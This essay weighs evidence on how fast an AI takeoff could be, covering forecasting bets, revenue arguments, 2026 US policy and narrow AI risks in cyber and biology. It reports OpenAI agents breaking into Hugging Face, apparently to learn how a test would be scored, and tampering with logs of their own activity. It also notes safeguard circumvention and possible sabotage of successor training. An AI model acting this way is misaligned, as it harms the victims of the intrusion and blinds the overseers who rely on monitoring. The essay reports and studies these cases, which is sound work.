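Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. The computing power used in large training runs doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020.

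The scorer did not pick a winner in the dispute over human knowledge, in which Yudkowsky had claimed AlphaGo Zero as a victory. Language models are far more general than any Go program, and their developers train them on a large share of everything people have written. If these models are closer to AGI than AlphaGo Zero is, the evidence leans towards Hanson. Overall, the scorer put Hanson a little ahead, or level with Yudkowsky if one gives Cyc a lot of weight.

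Five judgments by one reader who skimmed parts of a 700-page book are weak evidence. They also aren't independent, because the two about sharing address nearly the same question, and commenters disputed both. One wrote that companies mostly train new models from scratch, and that merging two networks usually works only if they started training together. Another argued that Hanson's admiration for Cyc showed that he expected every skill to need its own engineering. On that reading, a simple network that learns to converse, translate and write code should have astonished him. A third credited Yudkowsky with being right about the generality of modern AI, and Hanson with being right about the importance of computing power and large investments.

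Soares and Bensinger concede that MIRI was slow to see how far deep learning might go. In January 2015 Soares gave it a 10 to 40 per cent chance of leading all the way to AGI. But they say the argument for recursive self-improvement was meant to show how far AI could surpass people, and that AlphaGo's successors confirmed this. A reader replied that MIRI had once sought money to build a seed AI itself, so it had meant recursive self-improvement as a plan as well as an argument.

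The predictions that Hanson got right bear mainly on whether one small project could get far ahead of everyone else. For instance, if AI needs huge numbers of chips, a small group will struggle to start a takeoff unnoticed. None of the five tested how quickly AI would improve once it could do AI research by itself, which was the main question in the debate.

### A bet made in advance

Christiano and Yudkowsky did agree on one test beforehand. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano recorded their forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. He put the chance of an AI performing at gold-medal level at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 at less than 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more.

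At those figures, a gold medal would have doubled the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's judgement over Christiano's, while failure would have shifted them towards Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1 (92 ÷ 84). Christiano also said that a gold might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, because it would suggest to him that takeoff depended more on engineering effort and social facts than on slow, smooth growth of models. OpenAI and Google both reached gold in July 2025, and Christiano agreed that he had lost.

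He had warned that the bet would not test his main claim. Few people had invested in AI that proves theorems, so there was hardly any trend to break. He made the same exemption for Go, but it is more convincing here because he stated it in advance. Because his view exempts neglected fields, it still has to be tested in fields where many people have invested.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* describes the 2025 result as incremental. The systems solved easy and medium problems, which earlier systems could already solve, though less reliably, and failed on one of the three hardest problems since 2000. (A year later, AFP reported that two Chinese companies had announced perfect scores.) Epoch AI and Christiano can both be right, because the gold was surprising to someone with Christiano's 2021 expectations but much less so to someone who had watched AI reach silver-medal standard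 in 2024. A forecaster who changed their mind in 2024 shouldn't count the same progress again in 2025.

### Christiano's argument from revenue

In a 2023 exchange with Byrnes, Christiano proposed a test that doesn't depend on a neglected field. He reasoned that general AI systems should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive if takeoff is gradual, and less if it is sudden, though it isn't clear how much less. He spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10 million, about what ten people in a basement might bring in, to $10 trillion. Each tenfold step then has a one-in-six chance of containing the revenue at which takeoff interrupts growth.

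Revenue of $1 billion is two steps up from $10 million. A third of the possibilities on the sudden view had therefore run out, leaving two-thirds. If people who expected a gradual takeoff were certain that revenue would pass $1 billion, the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ ⅔, or 3 to 2 in their favour. For revenue R in general, it is

1 / (1 − log₁₀(R / $10 million) / 6).

| Annual revenue reached | Possibilities left on the sudden view | Ratio in favour of gradual takeoff |
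|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 67% | 1.5 to 1 |
| $50 billion | 38% | 2.6 to 1 |
| $100 billion | 33% | 3 to 1 |
| $1 trillion | 17% | 6 to 1 |

OpenAI alone had annualised revenue of about $50 billion in November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. The ratio of 2.6 includes the earlier 1.5, so we shouldn't multiply them. It also assumes that this much revenue was certain under the gradual view. If the chance was only 80 per cent, the ratio falls to about 2.1.

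Until a sudden takeoff happens, the test can only count against it. Christiano accepted this. Similarly, if Alice thinks the world will end at midnight and Bob thinks it could end at any moment before then, every hour that passes without the world ending makes Bob's view less likely.

Byrnes objected that he had never made the prediction Christiano attributed to him. He expects AGI to come from a different kind of AI, so his belief in a sudden takeoff doesn't imply any prediction about language model sales. He compared this to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't predict the half-life of tritium and shouldn't be treated as if it made every half-life equally likely. To forecast AI revenue, he would look at markets. Translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry, and computers had been doing some of it badly since the 1990s, so he thought $1 billion in AI revenue should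 have surprised nobody.

Christiano answered that Byrnes could hold any view he liked about AGI, but that a claim about takeoff speed is also a claim about what happens before AGI. If other AI transforms the world first, the takeoff is gradual by definition, so Byrnes must expect today's kind of AI to level off before it does that. Byrnes agreed, and suggested that this kind of AI might matter about as much as the internet or the car. Christiano asked why it should stop there rather than at ten times as much. He thought a believer in sudden takeoff could avoid the question only by expecting AGI so soon that other AI had no time to grow.

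Both points seem right, so whether the 2.6 applies to a forecaster depends on what they expected. Someone who expected a small team to build AGI before AI became much of a business should have changed their view a lot by now, but someone who always expected AI to be worth as much as the internet has little reason to update at $50 billion and would do most of their updating between $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

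Byrnes also made a prediction that we can test sooner, that systems based on language models would level off while they mainly helped skilled people rather than replacing them. Anthropic reports that AI now completes a quarter of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision. This counts somewhat against his prediction, though people still supervise the work.

### Uneven skills and flat output

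Uneven capabilities have upset forecasts on both sides. Yudkowsky expected that doing even one research job as a human does would take a whole mind, which fits poorly with today's models. He also says he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. In the years between, people have had time to sell AI products and argue about laws.

An AI can improve steadily for years before the improvement shows up in the economy, which is a difficulty for Christiano's side. Suppose a report takes a person ten hours to write. An AI drafts it in minutes, but a person then needs two hours to check it. Checking still takes two hours whether the AI makes a serious mistake in one report out of five or one in fifty. When mistakes become rare enough for the company to stop checking, the human time falls from two hours to none. *A slow takeoff might still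 look fast* makes a similar point about the whole economy, where gradual progress in AI could show up suddenly in output.

Yudkowsky predicted in 2021 that world output would barely move before AGI. He argued that production has many stages, so speeding up one achieves little, and that regulations keep AI out of others. As an analogy, he said that having 95 per cent of the technology for an artificial organism that can copy itself wouldn't deliver even 10 per cent of the impact. Cotra replied that AI could bring huge gains in lightly regulated work such as software, manufacturing and logistics.

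World output is still growing by around 3 per cent a year. Yudkowsky predicted this, but we would also see it if takeoff were gradual and decades away. It is mostly evidence against a takeoff that is both gradual and close. For output to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2028, after two years of 3 per cent growth, it would have to grow by about 37 per cent in each of 2027 and 2028. So anyone who expects superintelligence by then should now expect a takeoff that is fast by Christiano's definition.

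A forecaster might think that a gradual takeoff is equally likely to end by 2028 or decades later, and that flat output in 2026 has a 10 per cent chance in the first case and is certain in the second. Flat output then has a 55 per cent chance overall if takeoff is gradual. If it is certain under a sudden takeoff, seeing it multiplies the odds of a sudden takeoff over a gradual one by about 1.8. The expected date changes more, because the chance that a gradual takeoff ends by 2028 drops from 50 per cent to 9.

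Narrow AI may have been important even if takeoff is fast in this sense. AI that mostly works on software could transform AI research while output elsewhere hardly changes.

### Observations that would separate the views

Christiano's definition has a version that forecasters could check sooner. According to Astral Codex Ten, he also expects output to double over eight years before it doubles over two. An eight-year doubling needs growth of only about 9 per cent a year, but it takes eight years to observe, which is too slow to help forecasters if AGI is close.

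What the economy produces may be a better guide to takeoff than its total size. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky said that a 10 per cent rise in world output would interest him if it came from a quadrupling in the production of computing power. AI would then be helping to make the chips that run more AI. Christiano expected hardware and software to make up 10 to 20 per cent of output by the time AI took over the work of improving itself. If AI takes over that work while their share is still much smaller, he will have overestimated how much they would grow first.

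Forecasters will learn more from AI revenue as it grows. According to a reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, revenue of tens of trillions of dollars a year would make a slow takeoff very likely. At tens or hundreds of billions, the likelihood would depend on how much investors were willing to stake on AGI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said he would be influenced by big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, and he suggested tracking how many American jobs are automated over time.

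The most useful evidence about Byrnes's view would come from a new kind of AI that draws little on language models. If such a system went from its first impressive results to beating experts within months, on modest hardware, the revenue of today's companies would look like a poor guide to takeoff. If it needed years of improvement and a great many chips, the world would have time to react even though the system came from a separate line of research.

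The most direct test is to see how far AI systems get when working alone. Christiano suggested asking how long a given system would take to reach superintelligence with no human help. He expected this time to shrink smoothly, perhaps halving each year, so that a system needing two years would appear well before one needing two hours. Yudkowsky expected a threshold below which a system would get nowhere however long it ran. Researchers can already test this by leaving AI systems to improve other AI systems for longer and longer periods. Steady gains in how far they get would favour Christiano. If systems kept stalling at the same point until one suddenly got past it, that would favour Yudkowsky, but forecasters might find out only as takeoff began.

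## How progress before takeoff shapes companies, laws and governments

If takeoff lasts six weeks, the same people will probably be running the leading AI company at the end as at the start, under the same politicians and laws, because there will be little time to change them. Narrow progress can affect the outcome by changing any of these beforehand. For example, a popular product might earn a company enough money to outbid its rivals for chips, or a legislature might act after an accident frightens voters.

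In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the past century's technology arriving ten times as fast to show how short time would be. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

### Which effects could last

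*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) contrasts two ways of thinking about advanced AI. From the superintelligence perspective, the main danger is an AI far more capable than people, so the priority is to help the few groups likely to build it do so safely. From the general-purpose-technology perspective, AI resembles electricity or steam power, and even mundane AI can change wages, surveillance, markets and the balance of military power. Dafoe thinks the first perspective is most useful if takeoff is fast. But he argues that people who worry mainly about superintelligence still need the second, because it helps them anticipate and shape the political and economic conditions in which superintelligence would emerge.

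Dafoe's historical example is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee an arms race. When governments negotiated in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on details that no early plan could have covered, including espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe and the personalities of a few officials. Dafoe expects any detailed plan for controlling AI to fail if it is written many years ahead. He thinks it is more useful to have competent people whom decision-makers already trust.

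*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) lists five areas in which AI could have lasting effects: science, cooperation, power, epistemics (how people form beliefs) and values. Clarke and Whittlestone think AI could have such effects without reaching AGI. For example, a company with more data, chips and talent can build better products, and its sales then bring it more of all three.

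A large effect can also be temporary. If AI tools helped people reach better moral views ten years early, later generations might have reached them anyway. Clarke and Whittlestone think the head start could have a permanent effect if people made an irreversible decision in those ten years, such as how to design global institutions. To answer the irrelevance argument, we need to find decisions that people will make before or during takeoff and that a superintelligence will not make again.

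MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that we can leave some problems to superintelligence. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, spending more on searching by hand will do little good, because the later results will far exceed the early ones. But they argue that other opportunities close before superintelligence arrives. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and will probably make major agreements about outer space by around 2027. The last important space agreement stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Other opportunities close early because change takes time. Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians and chief executives usually hold their positions for years, so the people in charge when takeoff starts may have taken those positions long before.

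Some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could agree in advance to share the benefits of superintelligence, whichever of them builds it first. Suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning and China has 20 per cent, and the winner would control everything. They could instead agree to split control 80 to 20. If each country valued control in proportion to its share, the deal would be worth exactly as much as the gamble. But if the value of a share grows as its square root, so that the first part matters more than the last, both prefer the deal:

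| | Value of the gamble | Value of the deal |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.80 | √0.8 = 0.89 |
| China | 0.20 | √0.2 = 0.45 |

Once the United States had won, it would get 1 by keeping everything and only 0.89 by sharing. So the deal needs a way to bind the winner, and it is hard to see what could bind a country with superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI might enforce treaties, but both countries would have to trust such a system before either won.

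Narrow progress can also remove this opportunity. If a country's coding models pull far ahead, it may become confident of winning and so have less reason to share.

### From hacking skills to export controls

In 2026 the US government responded to one skill of general-purpose models, finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directing agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order did not authorise agencies to require a licence.

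Even a voluntary framework was a change of course for Trump's administration, which had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day in office, according to the legal news service Mondaq (2026). Less than two weeks before the signing, Trump had postponed a ceremony because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting of top AI* (2026). The order followed heightened attention to what the leading models could do in cybersecurity, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The administration probably would not have acted when it did if the models had been poor at hacking.

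The same skill determined which models the framework covers, since the director of the National Security Agency makes that decision using a classified test of cyber capabilities. A model that was excellent at AI research but poor at hacking could therefore fall outside the framework, though in practice the two skills probably go together because both depend on coding. If AI had first alarmed officials with its skill at biology, they would presumably have written a different test.

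Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department went much further and directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the directive covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's statement, published by MLex (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't tell in real time which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The legal publication Lawfare says the directive was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips.

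The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some users on 27 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. The June order had given agencies until 2 July to prioritise defending federal computer systems and to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. If the official described the aim correctly, officials used the withdrawal to gain time to prepare. Although nineteen days is very little time for a legislature, it would be nearly half of a six-week takeoff.

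Transformer argues that the administration had in effect created a licensing regime, since it could now force any model it thought too dangerous off the market. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…*, also calls it de facto licensing, and notes that by October the administration had still not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

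The directive's legal basis may be weak. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that it targeted the models themselves, not particular outputs that export law already controls. Commerce may have been trying to control outputs that did not exist yet, although its export bureau has said that potential access does not count as a "release". A future administration could also revoke the executive order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. Fragile rules can still matter in a short takeoff because they only need to last a few weeks.

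Restrictions in one country may also help competitors in another. The day after the directive, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released a model that anyone could download, and marketed it as offering access without borders. Z.ai must have built the model earlier, but the directive gave foreign customers a new reason to want it. If those customers leave American companies permanently, a rule meant to reduce danger could also affect who leads when takeoff begins.

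### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI would score the test. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. In September it shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. It then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI described its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Its most advanced models no longer have live internet access during training, and a central system can stop a training job's model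 output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also review a model before the company uses it more widely.

The break-in did not cause all of these events. OpenAI made the second pause after a different research model gained limited internet access, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. California's lawsuit is more directly connected to the break-in. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

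Some of these responses would matter more than others in a short takeoff. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total and covered only part of OpenAI's work, so they probably changed its position in the race only if a rival was less than a month behind. A court is unlikely to decide California's case within six weeks, but the prospect of losing may make OpenAI more careful in the meantime. The system for halting training could work even in a takeoff that lasts days, if someone gives the order and the AI has not found a way to disable the system.

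Less capable agents might not have broken into anything in July. OpenAI could then have learned about the weakness in its safeguards a year later, from agents that could do much more damage. Narrow progress can improve preparedness in this way, but only if the accident is serious enough to make people act and mild enough for them to recover.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees, and compared them to the government examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

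Evaluators with this kind of access could notice a takeoff that is invisible from outside. The AI Futures Project, an outside group, has already relied on METR's findings at Anthropic when it moved its forecasts earlier. METR could do that work partly because it had developed its methods on weaker models. If AI had gone from very poor to superhuman within a few months, there would have been no experienced evaluators.

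Neither company has agreed to let evaluators publish everything they see. Delaying publication by a few weeks would matter little in a takeoff of several years, but could keep a warning from the public until a short takeoff was over. Employees may also be wary of talking to outsiders. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to the manner of communication with METR. But OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported.

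### What governments have enacted

Much of the response to AI in 2026 was voluntary, temporary or still under discussion at the start of December.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| New York and California laws on the most advanced models | Enacted |
| Executive order of 2 June | Signed; developers take part voluntarily |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Imposed on 12 June and lifted on 30 June |
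| OpenAI's new training rules | Company policy |
| Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Agreements with the companies |
| California's case against OpenAI | Filed on 16 November |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Proposed in Congress |

A bipartisan draft from June, the same month as the order, would have temporarily overridden some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The three later proposals in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

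The proposals differ in how much they would require. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

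Suppose Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on 1 January 2027, which would be very quick. Most of its rules would take effect in July 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. If a six-week takeoff began in December 2027, it would end about five months before those rules applied. If the takeoff lasted two years instead, the rules would apply for its last 17 months.

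Unpassed bills may still have some value. After an accident, a legislature can act sooner if it already has a detailed draft and members who understand it. Dafoe similarly thinks that planning prepares people even when the plan fails.

### Yudkowsky's objection from Covid

Christiano expects people to already be alarmed when very powerful AI arrives, because weaker AI will have done so many strange things. In 2021 Yudkowsky replied that people who worry about AI tend to imagine governments reacting to a shock as they would themselves. He pointed to Covid, where rich countries had mostly got their own vaccines and were not scrambling to build more factories, while the US Food and Drug Administration kept to its usual leisurely pace. Politicians, he wrote, "have their own ways of reacting", and the measures he would have expected were not even under discussion.

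The events of 2026 partly fit this. The US government responded to a weakness in a model's safeguards by using export law against foreign nationals, although the weakness did not depend on a user's nationality. It acted within days of signing an order whose framework could not be used to require licences. Few people who had planned for such an event would have chosen this response.

But the government did react quickly. Measures that once interested mainly AI safety researchers, such as limits on the growth of capabilities, have reached Congress, though none has become law. Yudkowsky's objection works better against confidence that warning shots will produce good policy than against the claim that narrow progress changes policy, because a bad rule can alter who leads or what a company is allowed to do as much as a good one can.

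If takeoff lasts weeks, Yudkowsky's view implies that it will probably begin under rules governments made in response to some other danger, and that governments will have no time to replace those rules. If it lasts years, governments can respond to several shocks, but we shouldn't assume they will do better each time, since they had more than a year to learn from Covid before Yudkowsky made his complaint.

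### A takeoff that outsiders don't see

Public products and incidents can prepare the world only if they reveal roughly what AI can do. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that their staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use. Models kept internal could speed up AI research without any customer using them.

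The June order does little about this. Developers can ask the government to assess a model still under development, but the 30-day access period comes before a planned release to trusted partners, so a company that never plans such a release has no date to count from. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI partly fill this gap, but a project without a similar agreement could still keep its progress secret.

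If takeoff takes weeks, a laboratory's existing safeguards and a few executives' decisions may matter more than national politics. Earlier progress could still have influenced those safeguards and decisions, as the break-in seems to have done at OpenAI. If takeoff takes years, secrecy would be harder because of leaks, staff departures and large chip purchases, and outsiders would have more opportunity to use what they learned.

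### If institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, which is much slower. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence, partly because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

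On this view, even if AI research sped up enormously for six weeks, hospitals, courts and armies would change more slowly. Laws and institutions from before the takeoff would still govern how people used the new systems, and people would have time afterwards to correct mistakes. If progress took years, governments could reform institutions as they went along. Kapoor and colleagues favour such reform, and regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

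Yudkowsky agrees that institutions hold back current AI. In the same 2021 discussion, he said that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy took up most of the remaining time. He expects this to last until an AI can bypass the bureaucracy. Kapoor and colleagues' view is therefore most reassuring if powerful AI still needs people's permission and cooperation to act. If it doesn't, slow institutions would delay AI's benefits before takeoff but would not protect anyone once takeoff began.

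## What narrow AI could do in the early stage of a takeoff

Early in a takeoff, AI will probably be far better than people at some tasks and still worse at others. People trying to steer events and people trying to do harm will both have to use whatever tools exist by then. An AI that repairs software or finds faults in other AI systems could make the rest of the takeoff safer, but one that is good at breaking into power stations or designing weapons could cause a disaster before AGI exists.

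### Why the order matters

Suppose AI becomes able to break into most hospitals' computers in March, but can't find and repair the flaws that let attackers in until July. Hospitals are then nearly defenceless for four months. If the order is reversed, attackers find far fewer flaws to use in July. AI has both skills by August either way, so someone who compared only the AI systems of August would miss this difference.

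Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that if AI's skills stay uneven, the first society-wide harm will probably come from a system that is superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in others. Such a disaster could also change the takeoff. For example, an engineered epidemic might delay it by closing chip factories, or might frighten a government into seizing the leading AI lab.

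Defence is harder in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues think defence could keep pace with attack in computer security, where both sides work at the speed of software. In biology, AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

Ord expects recursive self-improvement to worsen this kind of imbalance, because it would probably speed up AI's capabilities more than safety research, companies' deliberations or society's ability to respond. He cites Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who have proposed a way to reduce the imbalance.

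### Speeding up protective uses

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose that people work on the most protective uses of AI now, so that these arrive earlier than they otherwise would. The main kinds of tool would work roughly like this:

| Tool | What it takes in | What it produces | Who must adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated safety research | Research questions, AI models to test, chips | Ways to train, inspect and contain AI | AI companies |
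| Forecasting | News, data, past forecasts | Probabilities, with reasons | Officials and executives |
| Cyber defence | Program code, network records | Reports of flaws, and repairs | Software makers and their customers |
| Negotiation | Each side's private aims | Deals that every side prefers to no deal | Negotiators on all sides |
| Verification of agreements | Data-centre records, sensor readings | A finding on whether each party complied | Every party to the agreement |
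| Pathogen screening | Orders for synthetic DNA | Warnings about dangerous orders | Companies that make DNA |

Supporters of the negotiation tool could build a test that scores the deals it proposes, since developers make faster progress on things they can measure. They could collect records of past negotiations as training data, write the software that connects the model to the diplomats' documents, and persuade an AI company to set aside chips for the work. They could also get foreign ministries used to an early version, so that officials are ready to use a better one as soon as it appears.

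Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think extra effort could bring a tool forward by many months or even years if few customers would pay for it. If a tool has obvious commercial value, companies will build it soon anyway, and extra effort may gain only weeks or months. They don't expect to bring any important tool forward by decades, but when AI is improving quickly, a few months could be enough to put a defence ahead of the threat it guards against.

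They also point out that anyone can start building a protective tool, whereas delaying a dangerous one may require many people to agree. They suggest that around 30 per cent of the people working on existential risk should focus on this now.

Some of these tools could do harm. Better coordination could help countries avoid a race, but it could also help a small group seize power. A government can use a tool for making binding promises to make binding threats as well. People might use such tools to make permanent choices they don't yet understand.

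Verification tools may be the hardest to get into use, because rivals have to adopt the same one. An AI inspector could in principle examine a country's data centres and reveal only whether the country had kept to a limit on training. But the country and its rival would each first need to be convinced that the other had not tampered with the inspector. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing verification tools in advance, which would leave time for these checks.

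### AI that does safety research

AI does best at safety research when it can score its own attempts. Chan and colleagues report that an automated system outdid human experts on one such problem, how to train a strong AI under the supervision of a weaker one. This problem matters in a takeoff because people would be the weaker supervisors.

Many safety questions are harder to score than capabilities questions. An AI can run an experiment to see whether a training method raises a test result, but nobody has an equally reliable test for whether a model is only pretending to share its makers' goals. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, at tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research, but thought this unlikely. If AI keeps improving fastest at checkable tasks, it may speed up capabilities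 research before it speeds up much of safety research.

A company whose automated researchers are less productive at safety than at capabilities could compensate by giving safety research more chips. If they were half as productive at safety, the company would have to assign two-thirds of them to safety for the two kinds of research to advance equally, and its rivals might assign a much smaller share.

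The automated researchers may also be untrustworthy. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could sabotage the training of its successors, and that recent AI systems have become harder to oversee. A company that practises on weaker systems may discover such behaviour while people can still correct it.

### Cyber attack and defence

AI was already useful for both cyberattack and cyberdefence in 2025. That year DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. A few months later Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, though only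 a few of the attacks succeeded.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also tried to tamper with the records of their own activity, according to Chan and colleagues. A tool that monitors AI systems is much less useful if those systems can alter what it reads.

Defenders can benefit from the same skills if they get them first. In June 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that it was giving Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing. The public got Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic reports that Glasswing's models have helped defenders secure critical software, although this is the company's account of its own programme.

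Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that models anyone can download are about four months behind the best restricted ones, so the defenders' head start might last about that long. If defenders need three months to find flaws, write repairs and get people to install them, they finish about a month before attackers can download an equally capable model. If they need six months, attackers have about two months to exploit the remaining flaws. The head start could also end early, as it might have when Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

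### The biology trial

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They gave 77 of them internet access and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, without instructions for the procedures or guidance on which materials to use.

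Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95 per cent interval ranges from a cut of about three-quarters in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase.

The AI group did somewhat better in other ways. In that group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, though this difference was not statistically significant either. More of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

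One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), said that many experts had expected a larger effect and described the result as a snapshot of mid-2025. One explanation was that beginners lacked manual skill, which no chatbot could supply. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tested this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reading participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at a task that began with choosing the right pieces of DNA, which participants could do entirely on a computer.

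The AI group's success rate for the manual work may have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent in the original analysis. That analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right pieces, of whom only 12 made the right product, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method. The models had often given incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

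### How far newer models have moved on

Newer models are well ahead of the mid-2025 ones at biology done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI outperformed beginners with only the internet, and sometimes experts too. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate across eight sets of tasks. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test on which experts averaged 0.22. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real risks.

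AI may also reduce the need for manual skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that agents match or exceed human experts on its tasks, which combine biology with programming. The researchers also had an OpenAI model write instructions for a laboratory robot, which then joined pieces of DNA.

We can't infer from these results how many beginners would now complete the 2025 trial. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial comparing the company's own model with a Chinese one, Kimi K3, and concludes that neither gave beginners material help. But participants only wrote plans, and one unusual result made the comparison harder to interpret. Anthropic more cautiously assumes that its recent models can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known chemical or biological weapon.

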